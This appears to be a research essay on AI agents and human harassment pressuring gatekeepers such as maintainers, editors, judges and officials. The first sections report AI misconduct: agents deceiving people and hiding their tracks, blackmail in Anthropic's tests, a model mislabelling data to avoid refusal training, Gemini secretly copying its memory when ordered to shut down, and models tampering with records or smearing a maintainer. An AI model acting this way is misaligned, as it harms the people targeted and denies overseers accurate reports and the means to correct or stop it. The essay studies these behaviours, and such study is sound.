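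### Persistence, dead ends and missing rules

AISI's explanation of the myNetwork incident is that the task was hard, the agent kept searching for a way to complete it, and deceiving people was one of the ways it found. The agent's personality plays little part in this explanation.

The faulty prompts that made the task look impossible explain only some of the runs, but they accidentally created the same kind of dead end that Anthropic deliberately built into its blackmail scenario. This weakens the criticism that such situations are too contrived to matter, because operators will sometimes set impossible tasks without realising it.

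AISI also names as a factor the lack of a rule against social engineering, which means manipulating people to get access or approval. It had not been clear that models with safety training needed one. In Anthropic's experiments, instructions that included a ban on using personal affairs as leverage cut Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96 to 37 percent. The "DO NOT ATTACK" section in AISI's later simulations prevented most attacks but not all. A missing rule can therefore explain much of the behaviour, but operators who add one cannot rely on the agent to follow it.

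AISI also lists open internet access and the lack of live monitoring. The access let the agent reach real people, and the lack of monitoring explains why nobody stopped it sooner, but neither gave it a reason to deceive anyone.

This account fits MJ Rathbun less well. Its operator had asked it to fix bugs in scientific software generally, and it had plenty of other projects to work on. Attacking one maintainer over a minor speed improvement did little for that goal.

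### Imitating a quarrel or pursuing a goal

Another possibility is that MJ Rathbun was imitating how people behave online. Models learn from internet text that includes angry posts by rejected contributors and the apologies that sometimes follow. An agent with a combative persona might produce the next step in a familiar quarrel without working out whether that would get its code merged.

Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail is a version of this. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes the company as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Kutasov and colleagues have some direct evidence. In a test of research sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which changed the character the model was playing but not what it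 stood to gain.

The AISI agent looks more like one pursuing a goal, because it kept adjusting its methods to the obstacle it faced. When Demir challenged its code in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. Imitation could still have played a part, since the agent must have learned from human examples how a fake colleague talks.

Anthropic's control condition doesn't show whether a model blackmails Kyle because it is pursuing a goal or because it is continuing a story. Without a threat or a goal conflict, neither explanation predicts blackmail. A better method is to keep the situation the same and change only what the misconduct would achieve.

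In an experiment by Lynch and colleagues, a model read records in which another AI had refused an instruction, and had to label each AI as compliant or non-compliant. The correct answer was always "non-compliant". When told that this label would be used to train future models not to refuse, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4 percent of cases. When told that the "compliant" label would be used that way instead, it gave the wrong label in 3.3 percent. The records were the same, so the expected consequence must have caused most of the errors.

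A similar experiment could simulate a maintainer rejecting an agent's code. The two explanations predict different results:

| Change to the simulation | If the agent imitates a quarrel | If the agent wants its code merged |
|---|---|---|
| The maintainer loses the power to reverse the refusal | It still attacks the maintainer | It turns to whoever has the power |
| The project bans contributors who attack maintainers | The ban makes little difference | It attacks less often |
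| Another maintainer offers a fair second review | It often attacks anyway | It takes the review |
| The refusal and persona file use flat, neutral language | It attacks less often | The wording makes little difference |

Lynch and colleagues wrote a scenario based on MJ Rathbun, but it tested how Gemini responded to a shutdown order, not to having its code rejected. In the test, Gemini secretly saved a copy of its memory files.

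The most useful evidence of why the real MJ Rathbun attacked would be its private reasoning before it published the post. Weighing the chance that public pressure would reopen the pull request would suggest that the agent was pursuing a goal, while writing mostly about insult and injustice would suggest imitation. The operator has not released logs of this reasoning, and a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what produced its behaviour. Imitation is the more plausible main cause, with the rejected code as the trigger, because the agent had little to gain and apologised quickly.

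How an agent behaves toward a gatekeeper may depend on why it attacks. An agent pursuing a goal may leave a maintainer alone once an attack cannot help it, but one acting out a quarrel may attack anyway, and may continue even after it gets what it asked for.

### What training cannot fix

Training can reduce both kinds of behaviour, but only if a model's developer does it and its users don't undo it. Shambaugh argues on The Shamblog that self-regulation by the major AI companies will not help with open models running on personal computers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can run a copy without the developer's monitoring and retrain it to be less restrained. MJ Rathbun's operator kept switching models, so good training in one of them would have protected Shambaugh only while the agent was using that model.

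An operator can also bring out bad behaviour without changing the model's weights. Kutasov and colleagues found that telling a model to "stop at nothing to achieve your goals" made it misbehave more. An operator could easily put a similar line in a persona file.

Operators who want an attack are a harder problem, because the agent only has to obey them. In one of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file to help a user blackmail a fellow board member over a vote. In another, a company founder wanted to hide a suspicious payment to himself. Claude Opus 4.8 tampered with the company's records for him in one of 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, Grok 4.3 in 19 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 in all 20. The scenario was not equally tuned to every model, but the results show that closed-weight models can also comply at high rates.

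A request for a smear may not look like misconduct. An operator can ask for a blog post about how a maintainer treats newcomers, supply a few false details and not mention wanting code merged. An honest critic might ask for the same post with true details, and the model often cannot tell the two requests apart. Training it to refuse both would protect gatekeepers from some smears, but it would also deny help to people with legitimate complaints about gatekeepers.

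## Harassment of maintainers, editors, moderators and peer reviewers

People have put pressure on gatekeepers for decades and AI agents for about a year, so evidence from human harassment is a better guide to what pressure does over months and years. Most of that evidence comes from surveys and interviews in which people describe their own reactions. Few studies measure what targets did afterwards, and the evidence that pressure reversed a decision comes mostly from single cases.

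### How an attacker gained control of xz

The clearest of those cases concerns xz, a compression tool that many Linux systems rely on. Lasse Collin was its sole maintainer and was unpaid. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs how he came to share control with an attacker, using public records such as the project's mailing list and code history.

In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent a small, harmless patch to the XZ Utils mailing list, and several more followed. On 22 April 2022, a poster named "Jigar Kumar" complained on the list that patches sat there for years and that Tan's would probably do the same. Lasse Collin, the project's maintainer, had already merged four of Tan's patches by then.

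On 19 May, someone using the name "Dennis Ens" asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Collin apologised for being slow. He wrote that his resources were too limited, that something had to change in the long term, and that Tan might have a bigger role in future.

Kumar's messages then became personal. On 7 June, Kumar wrote that there would be no progress without a new maintainer, because the current one had "lost interest or doesn't care to maintain anymore". Collin answered the next day that he had not lost interest, but long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. He added that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". Within a week, Kumar accused him of choking the project. On 21 June, Ens expressed sympathy about Collin's mental health, told him to be aware of his own limits, and suggested he hand over part of the work because "the community desires more".

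On 29 June, Collin told the list that Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already" and that a change was in progress. Tan was merging code directly by the end of December and published a release for the first time in March 2023. A co-maintainer could add code without anyone else approving it (The Intercept, 2024).

Tan waited almost another year, then in February 2024 hid a backdoor among the project's test files and released a version containing it. The backdoor would have let the attacker run commands on affected systems without logging in. Accounts with no other presence online then urged Debian, a major version of Linux, to adopt an updated release that also contained the backdoor. It had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora when a developer, Andres Freund, discovered it in late March.

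Nobody has shown who was behind the names Kumar and Ens. The security journalist Brian Krebs observed that many of the email addresses involved appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. Kumar and Ens also never appeared on the mailing list again. Both facts suggest that they were sock puppets.

The *Timeline of the xz open source attack* concludes that the pressure worked, which is probably right, though the emails may not have been decisive. Collin raised the idea of a bigger role for Tan on 19 May, before anyone had attacked him personally. He needed help, and Tan had been providing it. The later messages probably made the handover faster or more complete. Collin did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment, so this inference rests on the order of the emails.

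The case also meets most of the criteria for reputational coercion. Kumar and Ens made a clear demand and targeted Collin's standing with his software's users. They accused him of having lost interest, which by his own account was false. Their complaint that he was slow was true and relevant, so it was harder to dismiss. The pressure stopped once he agreed to a change. It was mild compared with a smear, because nobody threatened to tell his employer or the wider public anything about him.

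Kumar and Ens applied very little pressure. The timeline lists seven messages from them over nine weeks, which a person could write in an afternoon. Most of the operation's effort went into Tan, who had to do competent, useful work for more than two years. Agents can now do much of that work too. In the myNetwork case, an agent supplied both the contributor and the apparent supporter within a single test, although it didn't put in the long period of work that made Tan believable.

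By becoming a co-maintainer, Tan also gained far more than a merged patch, since Tan no longer had to persuade a maintainer to accept changes. A count of changed decisions would have shown nothing unusual, because Collin chose his own co-maintainer and the early patches were fine.

### Toxicity and burnout in open source

No survey shows how often maintainers give in to pressure like this. The largest study of hostility toward developers counts toxic comments. In *The Landscape of Toxicity*, Sarker, Turzo and Bosu (2025) used software trained on programmers' discussions to label 101.5 million pull request comments from 2,828 GitHub projects as toxic or not, and checked a random sample of 600 by hand. Profanity was the most common form of toxicity, followed by trolling and insults.

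Toxicity was higher in popular projects and lower in projects that had corporate sponsors or resolved a larger share of reported issues. The sponsorship finding fits the idea that organisational support protects maintainers, but companies may simply run different kinds of projects or enforce stricter rules. People who had written toxic comments were more likely to write them again and to become targets themselves, so some of this hostility comes from quarrels rather than campaigns against innocent maintainers.

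Sarker and colleagues stopped collecting data in January 2023 and removed the bot accounts they could identify, so their results describe human behaviour before agents arrived. Researchers sometimes define toxicity as behaviour likely to make someone leave, but counting it does not show that anyone left. For evidence that people leave, Sarker and colleagues cite earlier surveys, interviews and personal accounts by long-term contributors.

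*BurnRiSc* (2026), which proposes screening for burnout using public traces of developers' activity, explains why better evidence is scarce. CHAOSS, a Linux Foundation project that defines measures of open-source health, measures burnout only through surveys and interviews. Researchers therefore have to recruit every participant, and cannot easily check whether the risk of burnout rises after a project becomes popular or falls when it gains maintainers or money. Maintainers also have no manager to reassign their work and no organisation in a position to notice that they are struggling. Many projects depend on very few people, whose departure is a leading cause of project abandonment.

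For maintainers, then, the evidence of harm is mostly self-reported, and the best evidence that pressure changed who decides is one exceptional attack.

### Wikipedia editors

Researchers can measure more on Wikipedia because it keeps a public record of every edit. Smirnov, Oprea and Strohmaier (2023), in *Toxic comments reduce the activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia*, analysed all 57 million comments on the personal discussion pages of 8.5 million editors in six languages. They counted the days on which an editor made at least one edit in the 100 days before and after receiving a toxic comment. They then made the same comparison for similarly active editors who had received an ordinary comment:

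change due to toxicity = (days after − days before, toxic comment) − (days after − days before, ordinary comment)

After a toxic comment, Wikipedia editors lost more active days on average than a comparison group. The difference ranged from about a third of a day on the Italian edition to almost two days on the French edition, and was 1.2 days on the English one. For example, if editors went from 20 active days to 17 while the comparison group went from 20 to 18, the estimated loss would be one day. Individual responses varied widely, from editors who stayed as active as before to some who never returned.

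Toxic comments also made people more likely to leave for good, however many edits they had already made. But the baseline risk of leaving falls steeply with experience, from 47 percent after the first edit on English Wikipedia to 0.7 percent after the hundredth. Gatekeepers are mostly experienced, so far fewer of them than newcomers should leave after a single nasty comment. Gatekeepers may become harder to replace later, because fewer newcomers will have stayed.

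In a simulation by Smirnov and colleagues, about 200 of 1,000 new editors became long-term contributors in a setting without toxicity, but almost none did in a highly toxic one. The toxic setting is an extreme case, because editors in it face a heightened risk of leaving after every edit.

The comparison group makes this stronger evidence than a survey, but it doesn't establish the cause. Toxic comments often follow an edit that someone disliked, and an editor might have left because of the dispute rather than the comments. The study also measures activity rather than decisions, so it cannot show whether editors who stayed became more reluctant to delete an article or revert a change.

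Smirnov and colleagues report on a 2015 survey in which 3,845 Wikipedians chose to take part. Among those who had witnessed harassment, 20 percent said they had stopped contributing for a while, 17 percent said they had considered stopping for good, and 5 percent said they had stopped altogether. People with bad experiences may have been more willing to respond, while those who had left completely were harder to reach.

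Wikipedia's most powerful gatekeepers are its administrators, who can delete pages and block users. If harassment were driving them out, their departure rate should be rising. *Fueling Volunteer Growth* (Asikin-Garmager, Liou and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a rise in the logs of 284 language editions since 2018, and surveyed more than 800 current administrators and 2,000 editors who were eligible for the role. Departure rates had stayed largely stable. The number of administrators had still fallen on almost two-thirds of the most active Wikipedias, mainly because of a shortage of recruits.

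The theory of threats against officials predicts that pressure keeps good candidates from applying, and the evidence on Wikipedia administrators partly fits. But the main barriers were more ordinary. Many eligible editors knew little about the role, found the requirements unclear or had no interest in it, and the public selection process was demanding and stressful. Serving administrators faced pervasive conflict but remained highly motivated. The interviews with former administrators offer limited reassurance because nobody who had become completely inactive replied, and that group would include anyone whom harassment had driven off Wikipedia entirely.

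The best-known recent campaign against editors was a plan by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, to "identify and target" volunteer Wikipedia editors who it said were abusing their position by publishing antisemitic content. The Forward reported the plan in January 2025. According to documents it obtained, Heritage staff intended to use facial recognition software and a database of hacked usernames and passwords.

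Complaining about antisemitic content is legitimate, and Wikipedia has public pages for disputing an article's content. Identifying the writer shifts the pressure from the edit to the person. The documents were a pitch to prospective donors, so they are evidence of a plan, not of what happened to any editor.

If the aim was to make editors more accommodating, the immediate effect was the opposite. Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia Editors Blacklist Heritage Foundation* (2025) reports that by March, editors had decided to blacklist the foundation's website. That collective decision would not show whether individual editors had quietly begun to avoid the articles in question.

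The Wikipedian's *The Top Ten Wikipedia Stories of 2025* describes governments demanding information about users and others openly targeting editors for doxxing (publishing their private details). According to 404 Media, the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, received 26 formal requests for user information in the first half of 2024 and provided it in only two cases. Lermen and colleagues' experiments on pseudonymous accounts suggest that an AI agent might not need such a request to identify an editor.

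### Platform and forum moderators

*AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) cites a 2019 study by Matias, in which Reddit moderators often received complaints about their decisions that included profanity, racist slurs and threats of violence. The review also lists being targeted by users among the causes of moderator burnout, along with the volume of work, emotional labour, poor tools and offensive content.

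In a 2022 study, volunteer moderators gave lack of time and struggles with other moderators as their two most important reasons for quitting, so hostile users may not be the main reason moderators leave. Asikin-Garmager and colleagues also list conflict, burnout and unsupportive leadership among the reasons volunteers on Facebook and Reddit often quit. A harassment campaign could make all of these problems worse. A hundred complaints take up a moderator's time even if none is frightening, and colleagues may disagree about whether to give in.

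More recent figures come from networks such as Mastodon, where volunteers run many of the servers. *The 2025 Social Web Trust & Safety Report Is Here* (2026), a survey by IFTAS, which supports these volunteers, found that one in five administrators and moderators reported trauma or exhaustion. The average team had one moderator for every 3,500 users, a worse ratio than before, and most named spam as their top concern. The figure for trauma or exhaustion does not separate cases caused by harassment from those caused by overwork or exposure to disturbing material.

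No moderator case has a record like that of xz, where outsiders can read each message and see what the target did next. Hate raids on Twitch, a form of brigading, are well documented, but they mainly target streamers rather than the moderators who clean up. The only evidence of the suspected forum brigade in November 2026 is the moderator's own letter. Neither case shows how often brigades get a removed post restored.

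Mass reporting, in which many accounts complain to a platform about the same user, could also put pressure on moderators. If the reports trigger an automatic suspension, the moderator loses access even if they haven't changed any decision. Automated systems can lock out innocent people, as Meta's did in the "Baby Mia" case, although that case did not involve mass reporting. The tactic is therefore plausible, but its effect on moderation decisions has not been measured.

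Resignations can also do more damage in moderation than elsewhere. According to *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares*, some moderators close their community rather than let someone else run it. A campaign that drives out such a moderator gains nothing and deprives everyone else of the forum.

### Scientists who withdraw from public comment

Fähnrich, Almeida and colleagues call the evidence on hostility toward scientists inconclusive in *Scholars Under Attack*, the newest overview of the subject and an editorial introducing nine articles published in 2026. The field relies heavily on case studies and interviews that use different definitions, and without long-term data researchers can hardly tell whether attacks are increasing. Fähnrich and colleagues also point out that hostility sometimes backfires by making its targets more visible or more resilient.

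*Public backlash against science communicators*, also from 2026, draws on interviews with people in the field about the effects of backlash. The interviews cannot establish how common withdrawal is, but all the interviewees reported cases of scientists censoring themselves or assumed that it happened. Some of the scientists they described had abandoned a contested topic, while others had turned down particular interviews or left a platform. The withdrawal was rarely total or permanent. The most visible scientists also tended to be those willing to tolerate sustained hostility, so anyone judging by who still appears in public would underestimate the effect.

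In *Coping with an antagonistic climate*, several researchers said they had left social media because of the hostility there. One described forestry scientists who had decided not to discuss the subject on Twitter. The public may lose some expertise when researchers leave a platform, but their leaving doesn't show that they changed their findings or peer reviews.

The best numbers come from *Stress and Quits Among Intimidated Scientists* (Peetz, Murray and colleagues, 2024), a survey of researchers with papers on climate, food and plants, and astronomy in 2020. Of the 2,086 who answered the relevant questions, 41 percent had experienced at least one of nine kinds of intimidation in the previous five years. But the response rate was only 2.9 percent. If no one else among the roughly 70,000 people invited had been intimidated, the true rate would be about 1 percent. Peetz and colleagues therefore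 do not claim that 41 percent applies to scientists in general.

The survey is more useful for comparing the experiences of those who were intimidated. About a third of them had been the subject of a complaint to someone in their organisation, and 22 percent had seen adverse information about them spread or published. These two forms of intimidation are the closest to what an agent could do. A third of those whose most serious incident was a complaint said it had often made them feel stressed, as did a third of those whose most serious incident was the spread of adverse information. Intimidation from inside the workplace caused more stress than intimidation from outside.

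Among people who had asked senior management for help, 4 percent of those who found management supportive quit over the incident, compared with 21 percent of those who did not. People with supportive friends were more likely to quit, perhaps because their friends encouraged them to leave. The management comparison covers only 216 people, about 30 of whom quit, and those who left may remember their managers more harshly than those who stayed. Even so, the gap was similar whether or not people had often felt stressed, which suggests that management support does more than comfort the target.

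In surveys from the pandemic, the share of scientists reporting harassment varied with who was asked. *Nature* found in 2021 that 81 percent of 321 scientists who had spoken to the media about COVID-19 had received at least occasional personal attacks. *Raising concern over intimidation of scientists in the pandemic* reports that 15 percent described receiving death threats, and cautions that respondents had selected themselves. When *Science* surveyed COVID-19 researchers more broadly, most reported no harassment, according to Scimex's *Half of Covid-19 researchers say they never experienced harassment until the pandemic*. Harassment was especially likely to be reported by researchers who took certain public positions, such as opposing the use of ivermectin when good evidence for it was lacking.

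### Two campaigns for a retraction

Most of those surveys concern scientists as public speakers. When a scientist acts as a gatekeeper, by editing a journal or reviewing a paper, a campaign can try to reverse a specific decision.

In July 2025, the *Annals of Internal Medicine* published a study of 1.2 million Danish children that found no increased risk of chronic disease from aluminium in vaccines. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, called the study a "propaganda stunt" in an article on another website and demanded that the journal retract it. The journal's editor, Christine Laine, gave her account in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *RFK Jr. demanded that a scientific journal retract a vaccine study* (2025). Kennedy never contacted the journal, but readers' comments echoed his demand, and the journal received a large number of identical letters, many of which still contained the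 words "Insert your signature here".

Laine refused to retract the study. Scientific American's *RFK, Jr., Demanded a Vaccine Study Be Retracted* reports her public reply that retraction requires serious error. She told The Inquirer that for a moment she had thought, "We're never going to publish another vaccine study," but she rejected the idea as exactly the wrong reaction. Her remark is unusually direct evidence of how a failed campaign can tempt a gatekeeper to change the next decision. It exists only because she resisted the temptation and talked about it, since an editor who quietly rejected the next vaccine paper could give any number of ordinary reasons.

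In 2017, threats against the editor of *Third World Quarterly* led its publisher, Taylor & Francis, to withdraw an essay calling for a return to colonialism. After the essay appeared, more than 10,000 people signed a petition against it, 15 members of the editorial board resigned, and the author asked to withdraw it. The publisher replied that it could not simply withdraw a peer-reviewed article without grounds for retraction. Within two weeks it withdrew the essay, according to Retraction Watch's *“Credible threats of personal violence” against editor prompt withdrawal of colonialism paper* (2017). The publisher judged the threats serious, and someone had posted personal details that made the editor easy to identify.

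The publisher held out against open criticism, which was legitimate and came from people with standing in the field, but gave in when the editor's physical safety was threatened. The author's wish to withdraw also made it easier to give in. The case shows that personal threats can succeed after public criticism has failed, but it provides little evidence about threats to reputation alone.

The original decision had also been open to criticism. One of the two anonymous reviewers had recommended rejection, but the editor accepted the essay after major revisions. He received the threats, while the reviewers remained unnamed.

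### Who is exposed

Maintainers, editors, moderators and peer reviewers differ most in how easily an attacker can find the person who decides, whether that person can change the outcome alone, and who would help them.

| Gatekeeper | Is the person identifiable? | Can they change the decision alone? | Who stands behind them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole open-source maintainer | Usually | Yes | Often nobody |
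| Maintainer of a company's project | Usually | Sometimes, but colleagues can review it | An employer |
| Wikipedia editor | Often only by a pseudonym | Rarely, since others can undo an edit | Other editors and the Wikimedia Foundation |
| Volunteer forum moderator | Often only by a pseudonym | Often, in a small forum | Other moderators, if there are any |
| Journal editor | Yes | Often | A publisher |
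| Peer reviewer | Usually not to the author | No, the editor decides | The journal |

Sole maintainers are the most exposed because they are easy to find, have wide discretion and have no institution to defend them. Lasse Collin, who maintained XZ Utils, had no colleague to point out that the people demanding a new maintainer were strangers. Journal editors are just as easy to find and also have wide discretion, but a publisher can answer complaints and defend a refusal. Peer reviewers are the best protected because an attacker usually doesn't know who they are and would also have to persuade an editor.

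Maintainers, editors, moderators and peer reviewers all handle requests from strangers, but the stakes of their decisions vary widely. Removing a forum post may matter to one person, while a decision about a widely used package or a vaccine study can attract a long campaign. Written standards also limit some gatekeepers' discretion more than others'. Laine could cite a known threshold for retraction, but Collin had no rule to cite about how quickly an unpaid maintainer must answer.

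Having an employer does not always protect a gatekeeper. A university can defend its scientists, but a third of the intimidated scientists had faced a complaint at theirs. A volunteer maintainer may have nobody to defend them in that role but still have a day job, where an agent could send an accusation to managers who would have to judge it while knowing nothing about the volunteer work.

Pseudonyms offer less protection to people who write a lot in public, as active Wikipedia editors and moderators do. A peer reviewer who writes a few confidential reports gives an agent much less text to analyze, and an outsider would first have to obtain the reports.

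## Pressure on election officials, health officials, judges and AI auditors

Election officials, public health officers and judges get their authority from the law. Unlike volunteer maintainers, most have a salary, colleagues and some claim on police protection. They also face far more hostility, which researchers have tracked for years, so their experience is better evidence of what sustained pressure does. That pressure might change a ruling or a certification, make officials less willing to speak, or change who holds the job. None of the studies attributes any of the hostility to AI agents, and much of it consisted of threats of violence, which are more frightening than attacks on reputation.

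### Election officials

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York, surveys America's local election officials every year. In early 2026, 32 percent reported threats, harassment or abuse, down from 38 percent in 2025, according to its *Survey Finds Election Officials Remain Concerned About Safety, Lack of Government Support* (2026). Each survey has a margin of error of 3 percentage points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the drop. But officials who quit over harassment are missing from the next survey, which could make the job look safer than it is. The response rate was also low, with 834 of 8,760 officials replying to the center's *Local Election Officials Survey 2026* (2026).

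The 32 percent figure measures hostility more than coercion, because the survey counts offensive comments as abuse and none of its definitions involves a demand. Fourteen percent of officials reported threats of harm. About two-thirds of those had received a threat in person, most commonly at their office, and an AI agent could not deliver a threat that way. Even so, 63 percent of officials were concerned that AI would make their job more difficult or dangerous.

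More than half also worried that hostility would make it harder to keep or recruit election workers. About two in five of the officials who ran the 2020 election had left before the 2024 cycle, and the share was higher in large jurisdictions, according to WYSU's *Voting officials are leaving their jobs at the highest rate in decades* (2025).

That figure comes from the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank that worked with two political scientists to track 18,644 chief election officials across all 50 states. The center's *New Data Provides Insights into Twenty Years of Election Official Turnover* describes a steady rise in turnover over two decades, with only a slight uptick after 2020. In the updated series, which News From The States reports, turnover rose from about 28 percent in 2004 to 40.9 percent in 2024. Much of the increase came before the campaigns over the 2020 result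 and must have other causes, so harassment appears less important than the headline makes it seem.

Turnover among chief election officials in the West is close to the national norm. Issue One, a political reform group, found that 211 of 414 Western counties, or 51 percent, had lost at least one chief election official in the roughly five years since November 2020. At the national rate of 40.9 percent over four years, about 48 percent would leave over five. Issue One also reported, in words quoted by Fox News, that many left partway through their terms "for personal reasons". That phrase could equally refer to fear of harassment or to something unrelated, such as a parent's illness.

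The departures have cost election offices some experience. *The knowledge deficit* (2026), a paper by Civic Roundtable, a company that sells to government offices, reports that the share of chief officials with six or more years in the role has fallen from 60 percent in 2006 to 47 percent. But new chief officials average eight years in an election office, typically as something like a deputy clerk, according to Orey of the Bipartisan Policy Center (quoted in Public News Service, 2024). A clerk driven out by a campaign may therefore be replaced by someone who watched it happen, and who might be more cautious or more determined as a result. Neither the turnover data nor the survey results show whether any official certified an election differently.

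### Health officials

Departures among public health officials are more closely linked to harassment. *Pandemic-Related Workplace Violence and Its Impact on Public Health Officials* (Ward et al., 2022) combined press reports with a national survey of local health departments and identified at least 1,499 experiences of harassment between March 2020 and January 2021. Of the 583 departments in the survey, 57 percent reported harassment, according to HealthDay (2022). Over the same period, 222 public health officials left their positions nationally, and about 80 of those departures (36 percent) coincided with reports of harassment.

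The study cannot show how many of the 80 left because of harassment, since they were also working through a pandemic. Some of the other 142 may have left over harassment that nobody reported. The share who left because of harassment could therefore be higher or lower than 36 percent.

Press coverage gives a better idea of how people came to leave. In *Threats and harassment of public health officials in the United States*, Glenn, Keogh and Aldridge (2026) analysed 50 newspaper articles from 2020 to 2023 that described 87 incidents, 28 resignations and 11 firings. Glenn and colleagues warn against using these counts to estimate how common these events were. Their search terms included "resign", "quit" and "fire", which would have favoured stories about departures.

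One director in their sample resigned to protect her children, after receiving a promising job offer as a nurse. Her case fits the model of threats against officials, which predicts that people with good alternatives leave first. The firings show that an attacker who cannot influence a health officer can instead pressure the politicians above them. One dismissed official argued that her firing was meant to appease Republican lawmakers.

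Some health officers who stayed in their jobs lost the power to decide. *US Adults' Beliefs About Harassing or Threatening Public Health Officials* notes that states also stripped public health authorities of powers. Elected legislators are entitled to do that, and may have had reasons unrelated to the harassment. But removing a power would help someone who wanted an order lifted more than a resignation would, because the next health officer could not issue the order either.

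### Judges

The U.S. Marshals Service's *Protective Investigations* counts threats to federal judges, of whom about 2,600 are active:

| Fiscal year | Threats to judges | Different judges threatened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 403 | 302 |
| 2023 | 630 | 455 |
| 2024 | 509 | 379 |
| 2025 | 564 | 396 |
| 2026, to 15 June | 347 | 266 |

At the pace reached by mid-June, fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025, would end with about 490 threats, fewer than in fiscal 2023 or 2025. But another official count, of "security incidents of significant concern," rose 57 percent in the year to September 2025 and was on course to rise again, according to ABC News' *US judges reveal panic buttons, private security in chilling new reports* (2026). The two counts measure different things, so threats may have become more serious without becoming more numerous.

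In two studies from 2026, judges described how the threats had affected them. The Rule of Law Lab at New York University and the Berkeley Judicial Institute interviewed 34 federal judges for the first, and the Brennan Center interviewed 35, some of them retired, for the second. One judge in the first study admitted considering a different ruling to avoid hostility that could endanger the judge's family. The judge agonised for nearly an hour before issuing the ruling the law required.

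Nearly every sitting judge in the Brennan Center study said that threats had not swayed their rulings, according to Inkstick's *Deep Dive*. These denials are weak evidence, because a judge who said otherwise would be admitting to breaking an oath. The admission of fear is more informative because, like Laine's passing thought that her journal would never publish another vaccine study, it shows that fear entered into a decision that was still correct.

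Judges spoke more openly about leaving. Some told the Brennan Center that they had considered it, and others thought the personal toll could deter good candidates. Judge Abudu, quoted in The Law Reporters' *Threats Against Judges’ Families Are Undermining Trust and Confidence*, said that if the threats were meant to discourage people from joining the profession, they were "getting close to doing just that".

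Some of the intimidation costs almost nothing. Since early 2025, unknown people have sent unordered pizzas to judges' homes, many in the name of Daniel Anderl, Judge Esther Salas's son, whom a disgruntled lawyer murdered at her home in 2020. The senders show the judge that they know the address and, when they use Anderl's name, allude to his murder without stating a threat. *NYU’s Rule of Law Lab and Berkeley Judicial Institute Document Surging Threats* (2026) reports that federal law prohibits such acts but prosecutions are rare.

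Sentencing records offer a direct measure of how pressure affects judges' decisions, whereas interviews depend on what judges are willing to admit. In 39 American states, trial judges periodically stand for re-election. In *Accountability and Coercion*, Huber and Gordon (2004) reasoned that voters know little about a judge's work, so one publicised case can decide their opinion of it, and that voters notice lenient sentences more readily than harsh ones. Judges who want to keep their jobs should therefore give longer sentences for comparable crimes as an election approaches. Huber and Gordon found strong evidence of this pattern in 22,095 Pennsylvania cases from the 1990s. The facts of the cases are unlikely to explain it, because the timing of crimes doesn't depend on when a judge is up for re-election.

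Christian Dippel and Michael Poyker later added eight states to the three that earlier researchers had studied, and found the same pattern in only one of the eight, North Carolina. According to UCLA Anderson Review, judges became harsher only when they faced a competitive election.

These studies isolate one part of reputational coercion, the fear of how a decision will look, although elections are a legitimate form of accountability and nobody threatened the judges. That fear changed the sentences judges gave where a rival could take their job. This fits Leaver's finding that electricity commissioners with longer terms were tougher on the companies they regulated. Federal judges hold office for life, so they should be harder to sway with bad publicity, which may be why threats to their families are so prominent in their interviews.

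### Local officials and what they avoid

Mayors, councillors and school board members have to face voters again, and most have little security. *Strategies to Protect Local Elected Officials* (Midthun and Spear, 2026) reports that the Bridging Divides Initiative at Princeton University, which tracks political violence, recorded 14 percent more threats and harassment against local elected officials in 2024 than in 2023, and 74 percent more than in 2022. Threats spiked in 2025, according to the university's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2026). A *New York Times* investigation found thousands of violent threats against officials at all levels between 2024 and August 2026 (quoted in Political Wire, *Elected Officials Report Surge in Death Threats*, 2026).

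The Bridging Divides Initiative also surveys local officials. By February 2026, it had completed 13 waves with more than 6,500 responses and found that hostility had stayed high since 2022 (Bridging Divides Initiative, 2026 slides). The surveys ask what officials have become less willing to do. In late 2024, its researchers found particularly large effects on officials' willingness to post on social media and work on controversial topics. In early 2025, the survey of 400 local elected officials and 200 school board members also found that officials were less willing to take part in public events.

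In the third quarter of 2025, officials reported about as much hostility as in the quarter before, but more of them said it affected what they were willing to do. The chilling effect can evidently grow without more attacks on the officials themselves, because they also read about attacks on others. That December, one official told an interviewer about being afraid to go to meetings because "you read about it all the time".

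In an earlier Brennan Center survey described by Time, almost 40 percent of local officials, including half of the women, said harassment had made them less willing to seek re-election or higher office. Such statements poorly predict whether people will run. Reluctance to work on controversial topics is more informative because it affects what an official does now. A count of changed votes would not include a councillor's decision never to put a disputed measure on the agenda.

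### Whether campaigns work by attrition

These findings seem to support the claim that campaigns work mainly by wearing people down until they leave, and seldom by reversing single decisions. Judges say they have followed the law, while health officers resign. But concessions, unlike resignations, are usually not public, so the record would look much the same if they were common.

A fair test of whether harassment causes departures would compare places that had different levels of harassment but were otherwise alike. The American evidence does not meet that standard. Election officials left large jurisdictions at higher rates, but large offices also have heavier workloads and better-paid jobs nearby. The timing of health officials' departures is consistent with harassment as a cause, but the pandemic is an obvious alternative explanation. In both groups, harassment probably caused some of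 the departures, but certainly not all.

In Colombia, 48 percent of the mayors whom the FARC ordered to resign in 2002 had done so within two months, slightly more than the share of American election officials who leave over four years. The timing makes the threat the obvious cause, whereas no American study can establish that threats caused officials to leave. But the guerrillas had demanded resignation, so the mayors who left were doing what they were told. The case doesn't show that people leave when an attacker wants something else from them, and it depended on a believable threat of death.

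Pulejo and Querubín found that better-paid politicians faced more violence, which further complicates the claim. Higher pay gave those politicians a reason to stay in the job and resist, so pressure that fails to sway people may last longer instead of driving them out.

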